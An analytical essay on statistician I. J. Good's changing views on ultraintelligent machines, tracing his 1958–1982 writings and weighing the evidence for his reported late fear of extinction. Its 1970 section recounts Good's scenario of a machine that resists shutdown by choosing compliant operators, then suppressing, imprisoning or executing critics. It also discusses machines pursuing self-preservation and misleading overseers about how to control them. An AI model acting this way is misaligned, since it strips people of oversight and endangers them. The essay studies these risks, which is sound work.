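# I. J. Good's late doubts about ultraintelligent machines and the evidence for them

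## Who was I. J. Good, and what did he mean by an ultraintelligent machine?

Irving John "Jack" Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician and wartime codebreaker who wrote one of the earliest accounts of what might follow if people built a machine cleverer than themselves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he held that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* (2013), the documentary filmmaker James Barrat reported, from a short autobiography by Good, that by 1998 Good suspected such a machine would cause human extinction instead. Good's career and vocabulary help in judging how well the evidence supports this reversal, because he spent his working life grading beliefs by how strongly he held them.

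### From Bletchley Park to Virginia

Good was born in London on 9 December 1916 to Jewish immigrants from the Russian Empire. He told his life story to the statistician David Banks (1996) in December 1993, in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*. Good's father had left Poland at about seventeen because he was unwilling to serve in the army of a state that tolerated pogroms. Good was already chess champion of Cambridgeshire when he earned his doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941.

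On 27 May 1941 Good reported to Bletchley Park, the centre of British wartime codebreaking. Sandy Zabell's *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (2023) uses declassified papers to work out what he did there. For two years he worked in Hut 8, the section attacking the German navy's Enigma messages, at first under Alan Turing, the mathematician who had described the basic principles of computation before the war. He then moved to a section under Max Newman, where a machine called Colossus compiled statistics on enciphered teleprinter traffic at very high speed. Decades later, Good first dated this move to October 1943 and then to April. Zabell prefers September, the month given in an internal history that the head of Hut 8 wrote in 1945. Good could misremember his own past, but the 1998 biography is supposed to record what he thought at the time he was writing.

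Off duty, Good played chess and Go with Turing, and they discussed whether a machine could be intelligent. But he doubted that Colossus could work at all, because it had so many valves that some seemed bound to fail at every use. He lectured at Manchester University from 1945 to 1948 and wrote about ninety pages of notes on Newman's computer project. While there, he thought a single computer would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles. He told Banks both stories as examples of his own misjudgment.

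From 1948 to 1959 Good worked for Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency. He told Banks that he went back to secret work because he did not much like lecturing and because the Cold War was intensifying. He would not discuss the work itself. Near the end of this period, IBM hired him as a consultant for a few weeks to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn simple visual patterns. Good's research lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, which IBM issued in June 1959, dates from the same months. He told Banks that the Perceptron and a 1949 book on the brain by the psychologist Donald Hebb provoked him into writing the 1965 paper.

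Good also wrote the paper in a defence setting. After three years at the Admiralty Research Laboratory, he went to the United States in 1962 to work for the Institute for Defense Analyses. He finished the first draft in April 1963, and in the published version he thanked a typist at the institute. By then he held a fellowship shared between Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Zabell counts twenty of the first twenty-six years after Good's doctorate as years outside academia, mostly in defence-related establishments. When Good wrote about human survival, he had spent most of the Cold War up to that point working for the Western side.

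In July 1967 he moved to Virginia Polytechnic Institute, now Virginia Tech, in Blacksburg, and stayed for the rest of his life. He retired in 1994 but kept his office. He died on 5 April 2009, aged 92, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam*. The obituary covers statistics at length and has a line about his advising Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it doesn't mention ultraintelligent machines.

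In 1998 the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award, which gave rise to the disputed biography. The citation, in the society's profile *Irving John (Jack) Good*, credits him with contributions to computing as a cryptologist and statistician at Bletchley Park, and as an early worker on Colossus and on the Manchester Mark I, which it describes as the first stored-program computer. The 1965 paper is also missing from the citation and from the career summary above it. The award honoured his work in the 1940s, so if he used the occasion to revise a forecast about the future of machines, he did so without the award calling for it.

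### Pendleton, Holtzman and Barrat

Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind, and gave him a copy of the biography. She had become Good's assistant in Blacksburg in 1980, after he had gone through ten secretaries in thirteen years. He wanted to marry her. She was some forty years younger and declined, but she remained his closest friend, looked after his paperwork for about three decades, managed his affairs as his health failed and gave the eulogy at his funeral. Virginia Tech's obituary lists her among the survivors as a "devoted personal friend". Few people were better placed to know what was in Good's files. However, she was recalling the matter more than ten years later, the subject was not her field, and Barrat says she took some days to remember the occasion.

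Golde Holtzman, a fellow statistician, had a standing Saturday dinner with Good at a steakhouse in Blacksburg. He told Barrat that three things stirred Good's feelings: the Second World War, the Holocaust and the treatment of Turing, whom a British court convicted in 1952 over a homosexual relationship. In Barrat's excerpt, Holtzman discusses Good's character and his views on God but not ultraintelligent machines, so he is not a second source for the reversal.

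Barrat came to Blacksburg after Good's death to research his book *Our Final Invention*. He was already convinced that an intelligence explosion would end badly, and he wrote that when he read the biography, he found that Good shared this view. That is a reason to treat his account with some care, but hardly a reason to suspect he made it up. His excerpt also contains easily checked errors. It gives Good's birth year as 1915, places him in "Hut 18" at Bletchley Park, and says he was fifty-two when he moved to Virginia, though he was fifty. None of these errors affects the quotation from the biography, which Barrat presents as copied from a document he had in hand.

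### The machine and the explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would have to far outperform the best human at everything people do with their minds, including science, persuasion and engineering. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify, because chess is only one of those activities. Nor does a machine with the all-round ability of a brilliant person.

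Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it far better than its human designers. Since people managed to design this machine, a much better designer should be able to design a superior one, if one is possible. That successor would be a better designer still. Good called the resulting runaway growth an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

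Suppose a program that designs computer chips needs eight weeks to design a chip on which the program itself runs twice as fast. Its owners build the chip and move the program onto it. The program is now a faster designer, so the next doubling takes four weeks of design, then two, then one. Leaving out manufacturing time, the total never exceeds sixteen weeks, however many rounds there are.

The same arithmetic shows that Good assumed design would not get harder as fast as machines got faster. If every doubling takes twice as much design work as the last, the faster chip only cancels the extra work. Each round then takes eight weeks indefinitely, so growth is rapid but doesn't accelerate. If the work quadruples each time, the rounds lengthen to sixteen weeks and then to thirty-two. Which case holds depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and no definition can settle that. Good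 wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but he did not discuss diminishing returns in the passage where he introduced the idea.

He did take up two other objections. One came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognisable. The other came from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would not be worth the money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the price, so on his view the technology would pass through the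 human level quickly.

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be a vast artificial neural network, perhaps working closely with an ordinary computer. It would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would resemble raising a child. He supposed it would have to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts active at once, and he suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters to save wiring. He guessed that at ten dollars a neuron, simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. He did not give a detailed design. Most of the paper is about memory, meaning and the recall of information, and the section people now quote takes up about four of its more than fifty pages.

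### Partly-baked ideas and degrees of belief

Good liked to publish unfinished thoughts, which he called "partly-baked ideas". *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith, 1962) collected 123 of them from scientists and others, about twenty-five under Good's own name. Their subjects ranged from remote-control dentistry to precognition, and one of Good's dealt with the social implications of artificial intelligence. His opening essay defined a partly-baked idea as a speculation, a novel question, a suggestion for an experiment, a stimulating analogy or, rarely, a classification. Each had a "bakedness" below one, and possibly negative. Readers were to judge an idea by, among other things, its potential value, its originality and the chance that somebody could bake it completely. He also gave a mock-serious formula for how long an idea deserved to be. He wrote that it was "often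 better to be stimulating and wrong than boring and right". From 1968 to 1980 he edited a column for the *Mensa Bulletin* that published about 800 of these ideas, including a proposal for DNA fingerprinting.

Because of this habit, a striking sentence from Good is not by itself evidence of a settled conviction. But the habit does not justify dismissing everything startling he wrote, including the 1998 remark. He graded his ideas because he thought some were much better developed than others, and in the 1965 paper he said that his remarks about the machines, however fanciful they might look, seemed to him "very real and urgent". He also enjoyed a joke at his own expense. He credited one piece of work to a collaboration with "Sir K. Caj Doog", his own name backwards, so a biography in the third person was in character.

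Good's other habit, measuring the weight of evidence, came from the war. He was a Bayesian, meaning he treated probability as a degree of belief to be revised as evidence comes in. A Bayesian revises the odds on a hypothesis by multiplying them by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Turing had Hut 8 use the logarithm of this factor so that clerks could add scores instead of multiplying them. A clue ten times more likely under one Enigma setting than under the alternative scored ten "decibans" and turned even odds into ten to one. Good proposed rounding scores to the nearest half-deciban, a unit that changes the odds by about 12 per cent, and reckoned that this halved the work. He later called the logarithm the "weight of evidence" and said it had obsessed him ever since.

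Good also talked this way in ordinary conversation. He told Banks that most things are a matter of degree, so he called his philosophy "graded". If his numerical patterns in the masses of subatomic particles proved right, he said, whoever explained them would win a Nobel Prize "with probability 0.999". He had a "quarter-baked idea" that God sends more coincidences to those who doubt Her. Holtzman told Barrat that at some point Good raised his probability for God's existence from zero to 0.1. Strictly speaking, no evidence could have done that, because zero odds multiplied by any factor remain zero. Good must have decided that his starting point was wrong. He could have changed his mind about the machine for the same reason, or because he learned something new.

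In his 1965 paper, Good stated his claims with different degrees of confidence. He considered the explosion unquestionable and the double-the-cost estimate fairly probable, and thought it "just possible" that the machine need not be ultraparallel. In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer and mathematician, quotes Good's view that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but Good had told readers how confident he was in it.

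"Suspects", the verb in the 1998 biography, sits somewhere in the middle of such a scale. It means that Good took the belief seriously but did not claim to know it was true, and he put no number on it. Reading it as a confident prediction of extinction overstates his view. It would also be a mistake to treat each of his verbs as standing for a percentage. He could write without hedging, as he did in the 1965 sentence about human survival that he is supposed to have taken back.

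## How hopeful was Good in 1962 and 1965?

Good opened the 1965 paper with a one-sentence paragraph: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." According to Barrat, Good later abandoned this hope, so the size of his reversal depends on how hopeful he was to begin with. He had also raised the possibility of human extermination in print six years before that paper, so the danger can't have been new to him in 1998.

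### Utopia, extermination and a single oracle

Near the end of his lecture on the Perceptron at IBM in December 1958, Good imagined a machine that would cost about a hundred million dollars and could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also expected little warning, because a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was close to some critical size, and soon afterwards there would be a great many very good ones. He valued research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

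Good (1962) was more hopeful in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, one of his own contributions to *The Scientist Speculates*. Programs could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, and he thought some of the proofs were better than any their programmers would have found. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only the last million involved human forms, so he suggested that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

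Science would then develop far faster than ever before. Good expected medicine to make great advances from month to month, and thought that human scientists might end up in a supporting role. If properly "motivated", the machines could also make useful political and economic suggestions, which he said would be needed to make up for the problems the machines caused. Eliminating disease would cause overpopulation, and the efficient low-grade robots that the main machines designed would cause unemployment. Good thought that if the advice was sensible and the machines giving it looked impressive enough, people would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*, the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot.

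In 1958 Good had worried about which aim the machines would have. In 1962 he addressed a different worry, that machines could have no motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might turn out to have feelings after all. The missile shows that a machine can pursue an aim, but it is a poor example of an aim that people would want a very clever machine to have. Good did not discuss how anyone would check that a machine had such an aim.

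The one danger Good named was that the machines might fight each other. To prevent this, he wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations. If the first two appeared in America and Russia, they could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. Good called this a possible route to world government and added "Oracles of the world unite!" He was joking, at least in part, but in his scenario the machines decide this without the two governments having a say. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), lists two writers who turned much the same set-up into a warning in 1966. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, the superpowers race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the computers takes control of the planet. Cade argued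 that nations would have to hand over control to machines or be dominated by nations that had already done so.

Good hedged the 1962 forecast heavily. He guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", and allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and be no more than fantastically useful stores of information, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. If it did, the main hope of an explosion in the sciences and arts would lie with specially bred men and women. One of the book's editors added a note that some problems, such as psychical research, might defeat even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The note comes close to raising the question of diminishing returns, which Good did not address when he introduced the intelligence explosion in 1965.

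The chapter doesn't claim that people need the machine to survive. The two texts were written closer together than their dates suggest. Good based the 1965 paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, finished the draft that April, and amended it only slightly in May 1964. So within about two years at most, he went from saying the machine would speed up science to saying human survival depended on it. He may have changed his view, or he may have wanted a strong opening.

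### The argument step by step

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine by its ability and leaves its goals open. His step from there to the intelligence explosion also assumes nothing about goals, since it needs only a machine that designs machines better than people do. Up to this point, the argument applies equally to a machine that will serve people and one that will get rid of them.

Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine was the last invention "that man need ever make". But a machine that can invent anything removes the need for human invention only if it invents what people want. Good addressed this in a subordinate clause, which requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Without docility, the explosion still happens, but people have no reason to expect any good from it.

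The clause is also odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. The machine would already have to be somewhat docile for people to learn from it how to keep it docile. This might still work, since a machine might be cooperative at first and its advice might keep it that way. Barrat takes the clause to mean that Good did not believe people would know how to control the machine themselves. The wording fits this reading, although Good never quite wrote it. He also did not explain what would make the machine docile in the first place. He expected instructors to train it by reward and punishment, but he mentioned this to explain how it would learn the meanings of words.

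The proviso also covers only the first machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His modesty is appropriate for an engineer, but it is less reassuring if human survival depends on whether those principles include obedience.

Right after the proviso, Good remarked that it was curious how seldom people made "this point" outside science fiction. He probably meant the intelligence explosion as a whole, not just the problem of control. In the next two paragraphs he defended the idea of an explosion against objections, and he offered Bowden's joke about making brains by the usual method as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook it. His remark about "this point" is therefore weak evidence that he was warning of danger in 1965.

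Good gave no calculation for the estimate of double the cost in his reply to Bowden. The ladder from lizard to baby to Newton shows the kind of reasoning behind it. Doubling is the more cautious figure, since in 1962 he had allowed only a small percentage for the last step. In 1958 he saw a quick passage from useless machines to brilliant ones as a problem, because people would need time to adapt, but in the reply to Bowden he used it as a selling point.

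Good put his forecast in the paper's conclusions, which he described as primarily his own opinions. He wrote that it was more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century and would be the last invention people needed to make. It would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He had evidently abandoned the date of 1978, because elsewhere in the paper he expected the joint achievements of people and computers to attract large grants for further development by 1980. Such grants would hardly be needed if the machine had already existed for two years.

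The forecast omits the docility proviso. Read literally, it gives better than even odds that somebody will build the machine and that it will also be the last invention people need. The probability that the machine will be the last necessary invention, given that it is built, must then also be above one half. By Good's own proviso, it can be the last necessary invention only if it is docile, so he was committed to thinking that an ultraintelligent machine, once built, would more likely than not be docile. This is the closest thing in the paper to a number for his optimism. It may be more than he intended, because the reason he gave at that point was the intelligence explosion, and he may have dropped the proviso to keep the sentence short.

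### What supports the opening sentence?

"Depends on" implies that the machine is necessary for survival, not that it is sufficient. A patient's life can depend on an operation that may not be safe. Read this way, the opening sentence is gloomy about the state of the human race in 1965 but leaves open how well people would do once they had the machine.

Good did not identify what threatened human survival. His next sentence is about the need to understand the human brain. He came closest to giving a reason in two later remarks. One is that the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", which repeats his claim about survival more cautiously. The other is that machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men". The problems created by microbes must mean disease, but those created by men could be almost anything. Good mentioned no war, bomb or pollutant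 in the introduction, the discussion of the machine's value or the conclusions.

Barrat writes that Good felt humanity faced so many problems, including the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, that only better thinking could save it. In the excerpt, he cites no letter, conversation or passage for this. He later connects Good's view with Bletchley Park, reasoning that computing machines had helped to defeat one mortal threat, so a far cleverer machine might deal with humanity's troubles twenty years later. He calls this a "link in my mind", strengthened by Holtzman's remarks about the war and the Holocaust, and concedes that Bletchley did not lead directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

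The arms race is a reasonable guess. Good was working at a defence institute when he drafted the paper, and he had just written about American and Russian machines merging into a world government. He gave the first of the talks the paper was based on in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. It would be surprising if he never thought about nuclear war. But this is only evidence about his surroundings, and there is no similar evidence for pollution.

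"Early" also needs a reason, and Good gave none. Simple arithmetic can provide one, though it isn't his. Suppose that the risk of human extinction is 1 per cent every year. The chance of surviving fifteen years is then about 86 per cent, fifty years about 61 per cent, and a century about 37 per cent. Over an unlimited future it falls to zero. If a machine removed the yearly risk, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 86 per cent if the machine arrived after fifteen years, but only 61 per cent if it arrived after fifty. This would explain both "early" and "surviving indefinitely".

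Suppose that a machine built after fifteen years has an even chance of killing everyone, but that thirty-five more years of work would make it safe. The chance of survival is then 43 per cent if people build early and 61 per cent if they wait. So even someone convinced that people would eventually need the machine could prefer to wait. Good's sentence makes sense only if he thought waiting was more dangerous than building early, which he could believe only if he put the danger from the machine itself fairly low.

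The roboticist Hans Moravec later made the argument Good left out. In a 1988 passage quoted by lukeprog, Moravec wrote that an unstoppable virus, a major asteroid or the expansion of the sun would come sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture would handle such things better. In the same passage he wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence. This shows that a person can consistently think the machines both necessary and dangerous. It doesn't help much to explain Good's word "early", because the expansion of the sun gives no reason to hurry.

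### An uncertain sign

Two pages into the paper, Good tried to put a value on an ultraintelligent machine, starting from Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least a hundred thousand million pounds to the world. The machine would by definition be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". Because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he suggested valuing it at a "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about a thousandth of a Keynes, roughly a hundred million pounds, and joked that even this might be hard to raise without first building the machine. On these figures, the project would break even with a one in a thousand million chance of success.

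That sum ignores the uncertainty about whether the machine's value is positive or negative. Suppose the machine is worth V if things go well and does harm of the same size if they go badly, and let p be the probability that they go well. Its expected value is pV − (1 − p)V, or (2p − 1)V. If p is three-quarters, the machine is worth half of V. If p is one half, it is worth nothing, and below that its expected value is negative. Good knew how to do this calculation, and a few pages later he discussed the principle that a rational person maximises expected utility. Yet he put no probability on the bad outcome and priced the machine as though its value were sure to be positive.

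He did describe the bad outcome, in half a sentence: "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". In British usage a redundant worker is one whose job has disappeared, so he need not have meant that everyone would die. In 1970 he treated extinction as a further step. But he called redundancy the opposite of surviving indefinitely, which suggests something worse than unemployment. In the same passage he asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether people ought to dismantle one that had become obsolete. He predicted that people would fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them.

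This is arguably optimism with a caveat. The paper expresses hope in its first sentence, a price in megakeynes and a forecast for the century, but mentions the danger only in a proviso and an aside. Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, a post for the AI hardware company Graphcore on the eve of Good's centenary, holds that Good "fundamentally believed" the machines would benefit humanity. Toon quotes the opening sentence and the proviso in full, so his reading doesn't depend on omitting the caveat. But he leaves out the uncertain sign, and a company that builds hardware for machine intelligence has an obvious reason to favour this view of Good.

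Good may have been more divided, since he mentioned the danger every time he discussed what the machines would be worth, beginning in 1958, when he explicitly named extermination. At least one early reader, Julius Lukasiewicz, noticed both sides. In a 1974 passage quoted by lukeprog, he wrote that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant. Lukasiewicz gave equal weight to these two claims, which are Good's, almost in his own words.

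Good stated the hope and the danger together, but he thought the hope more likely to come true, and he wanted people to get on with building the machine. He was still an optimist, but a change in the odds could overturn his optimism without any new idea. Suppose, to invent some figures, that he gave humanity two chances in three of surviving the machine in 1965 and only one in three in 1998. The odds would have gone from two to one in favour to two to one against. That is a factor of four, or about six decibans on the scale he had used in Hut 8, where a single clue could count for more.

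### What the quotations leave out

Most people know the 1965 paper from a few quoted lines, and the cuts change how hopeful Good seems. The page of Good's sayings at organism.earth includes the survival sentence and the definition, but it ends the sentence about the last invention with a full stop where the proviso should begin. On that page, Good seems to think the machine will save humanity unconditionally. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* has the same full stop and also omits the survival sentence, so Good appears to predict the technology without any view on whether it would be good for people.

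Vinge kept the proviso in *Technological Singularity*, an essay that also circulates as *The Coming Technological Singularity*. But he began quoting at the definition, which left out the survival sentence, and after the proviso he skipped to the forecast in the conclusions, about forty-five pages later. He therefore also left out the uncertain sign and the redundant human race. Vinge then commented that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". This is fair if "pursue" means to explore at length, because Good gave them very little space. Readers who see only the quotation will suppose that he never mentioned them.

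In 2005 Virginia Tech reissued part of Good's paper as a three-page technical report, and the catalogue record uses the opening paragraphs as an abstract. The abstract includes the survival sentence unaltered, seven years after the biography in which Good is said to have withdrawn it. It omits the proviso only because the proviso comes later in the paper. The reprint is not evidence of what Good believed in 2005, but a reader who found the record would not learn from it that he had ever had doubts.

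Barrat first quotes the famous paragraph in its shortened form, then restores the survival sentence and the proviso and points out that writers almost always omit them. He concludes that Good was "acutely aware" the machines could turn out badly. But he also says Good thought of the explosion as an "inescapable and beneficial milestone". In the excerpt, he quotes the lines in which the machines cause social problems, perhaps solve them, and are feared, respected and even loved, but he leaves out the sentence immediately before them in Good's paper, about the human race becoming redundant. This omission makes Good look more hopeful in 1965 than he was, and so makes his change of view by 1998 look larger.

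## What did Good say about the danger between 1965 and 1998?

Good's remarks between the 1965 paper and the 1998 biography do not show a steady shift from hope to fear. In 1970 he described how a machine could stop people from switching it off, and what the world might be like after people had died out. In 1982 he raised the idea of building an ultraintelligent machine and then asking it about ethics. In a long interview in 1993, he discussed the 1965 paper without mentioning danger.

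### War and a film

Good went on thinking about threats to people after 1965. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* lists his *The Probability of War*, published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1966. Barrat guessed that war was among the threats Good had in mind when he said human survival depended on the machine. This title supports the guess better than the date of the Cuban missile crisis does, but it is only a title, and it mentions neither nuclear weapons nor machines.

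During those years, Stanley Kubrick was making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Kubrick consulted Good about computing and artificial intelligence, according to History of Information, and Banks printed a photograph of Good at the Borehamwood studios during production. In the film, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship. When it learns that two astronauts are thinking of disconnecting it, it kills all but one of the crew.

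HAL is not evidence that Good feared intelligent machines. Kubrick wrote the screenplay with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, and Good's advice on how a thinking computer might work did not commit him to the view that it would kill people. The historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi (2022) told colleagues on a mailing list that some of Good's ideas were in the film, but did not say which.

Kubrick had planned to open the film with a ten-minute prologue of experts discussing life beyond the Earth, but he cut it after the first screening for studio executives, according to the film website Scraps from the Loft. His associate Roger Caras had filmed twenty-one interviews in 1966, and Kubrick's questions also covered artificial intelligence and the future of computers. Good was an obvious person to ask, since he had also contributed to a symposium on extraterrestrial life in May 1964. If Caras did interview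 him, the transcript would be far better evidence of his views at the time than HAL's behaviour is.

### An association and a deadline

Two years after the film, Good (1970) returned to the ultraintelligent machine in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. The thirteen-page paper appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies* and covers computing from its prehistory to its future applications. Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had yet to arrive. By Ceruzzi's account, the sequence leads to a computer that spontaneously says "Cogito ergo sum", Descartes's proof that he existed, and shortly afterwards "I am that I am", God's words to Moses in Exodus. In the joke, the machine becomes something like a god very soon after it becomes aware of itself. In 1965, Good had expected a similarly quick transition.

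According to the abstract, he suggested that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, emphasised both its promise and its dangers, and proposed an association for dealing with the dangers. In the proposal, which lukeprog quotes, Good hoped that people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he gave this as his main reason for raising the matter. He set no separate date for founding the association. The year may come from the 1965 paper, where he expected computing to attract large grants by 1980, in which case he wanted the safeguards ready when the money arrived.

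In 1970 Good argued that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the consequences, "good or bad", would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them. In 1965 he had valued the machine so highly that even a tiny chance of success would have justified paying for it, and he now applied the same kind of reasoning to precautions. His emphasis had changed, since he had given the danger only half a sentence in 1965 and now thought it needed an organisation. He was not yet predicting that things would go badly.

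### Why the power switch might not help

Some people had suggested that operators should stand ready to cut off the machine's power. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good replied that it was not so simple. The machine could begin by recommending who should operate it and advising that they be paid well. It could choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs and so would have little reason to object when the machine replaced them with robots. After that, no human would be in a position to turn it off.

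The machine would still have opponents, whom Good called neo-Luddites, after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s. It could have them ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if that failed, imprisoned or executed.

HAL resorts to murder, and the last astronaut disconnects it anyway. Good's machine is more competent. It needs no violence until it is already secure, and at first it only gives advice that a sensible employer might take, such as using experienced, well-paid operators for an expensive computer. As a result, there is never an obvious moment for the person who controls the switch to turn it off.

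For this to work, the machine must want to stay on, and Good did not explain in the passage why it would. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a fear of death, because it will usually achieve less of that goal while off. lukeprog finds this idea in Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a self-improving computer worm comes to pursue its own survival as a means to other ends.

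Good's example also requires people to keep taking the machine's advice. An owner who never let a machine choose its own staff would block the first step. Good could have answered that a far cleverer machine would find another way. His example didn't have to be the most likely one, because he was only trying to show that a working switch doesn't guarantee safety.

The passage is hard to reconcile with his earlier hopes. In 1962 he had looked forward to machines so impressive that people would follow their political advice, but in the 1970 passage that same trust lets the machine take over. The docility proviso has a similar weakness, since a machine that wanted to escape control would have good reason to give people bad advice about controlling it.

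Good did not withdraw either idea in the lines lukeprog quotes. He concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", "if possible", just as they should with politicians. In 1958 he had wanted people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. "If possible" suggests that by 1970 he was unsure whether people could even tell what aim a machine had.

### A world with nobody in it

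Good also considered what would follow if the machines took over and people became redundant and "ultimately extinct". He thought the society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to find it interesting. He called this a "zombie world" and gave it a utility, or overall value, of zero. He judged it preferable to many past human societies, whose utility he thought had been negative because most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

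Suppose a society has ninety members whose lives are each worth −1 and ten whose lives are each worth +5. The total is −40, so an empty world, worth zero, would be better. Good's conclusion follows if value adds up across lives in this way. It does not apply to a society in which most people live well, and he limited it to miserable societies while they remained miserable. If machines can be conscious, the value of their world is the value of their experiences, which could be well above or well below zero.

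Oddly, valuing a zombie world at zero means that building the machine can have a higher expected value than not building it, even if it would probably kill everyone. Let U be the value of the human world without the machine, assumed positive, V its value with a machine that works out well, and p the chance that it does. Suppose that otherwise everyone dies, leaving a zombie world worth nothing. Building the machine then has an expected value of pV, which is higher than U whenever p is greater than U/V. If success would make the world a hundred times as valuable, a 2 per cent chance of success is enough.

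Good did not make this calculation, and most people would refuse the bet. But someone who held both his 1970 view of extinction and his 1965 view of the machine's value could think extinction very likely and still want to build the machine. So we can't infer what Good thought people should do from a fearful forecast alone.

In the same paper in which he imagined a computer locking up its critics, Good also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation. The name reverses the phrase "push-button war", and the idea recalls the American and Russian oracles that merged in his 1962 chapter. He was still considering computers as a possible remedy for war. lukeprog was collecting novel arguments about catastrophic risk, so his quotations make the paper seem gloomier than its abstract does.

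The warning seems to have had little effect. Ceruzzi came across the paper a year or two after it appeared, but he brought it up in 2022 because it contained the first public discussion of Colossus. Good published that discussion while his own role in the codebreaking was still secret, and he revealed his role only in 1976, according to Zabell. On the idea of an association, lukeprog refers readers to only one other work, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, from 1997. Lukeprog calls his timeline incomplete, so other people may have taken up the proposal, but he names no association founded by Good's deadline.

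### Building first and asking afterwards

Good's views during the rest of the 1970s are harder to trace. In 1971 he wrote an essay comparing human and machine intelligence. He also gave interviews to Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, and Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computing writer. Pat Hill of the science magazine *Omni* photographed him for its January 1979 issue. The essay, the interviews and the *Omni* issue could show whether his worries of 1970 had grown or faded.

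Good's "Ethical Machines" appeared in 1982 in the tenth volume of *Machine Intelligence*. In the lines lukeprog quotes, Good regretted that after 2,500 years the problems of philosophy were "nowhere near solution". If designers need the answers before they can make an adequate ethical machine, they may have to wait a very long time. Good offered an alternative that "cannot be ruled out", which was to produce an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems.

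His definition gives this plan some support. Philosophy is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass human philosophers at it. If the problems have solutions, the machine is more likely than any human to find them. The plan also removes a reason for delay, which matters if people need the machine soon, as Good thought in 1965.

The problem is that the machine must exist before it can deliver a theory of ethics. Until it does, people have to live with something far cleverer than themselves that nobody has yet made ethical. Something else must keep it honest in the meantime, and Good did not specify what in these lines. The machine he imagined in 1970 could easily have produced a moral philosophy that served its own interests, such as one that forbade people ever to switch it off.

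Knowing what is right also differs from caring about it. A machine could work out the correct ethical theory, explain it perfectly and still act on some other motive, as people often do. People would also find the machine's answer hard to check, because philosophers have been judging each other's ethical arguments for centuries without reaching agreement. A defender of the plan could reply that judging the machine's arguments is easier than inventing them, but that is less clearly true of ethics than of mathematical proofs.

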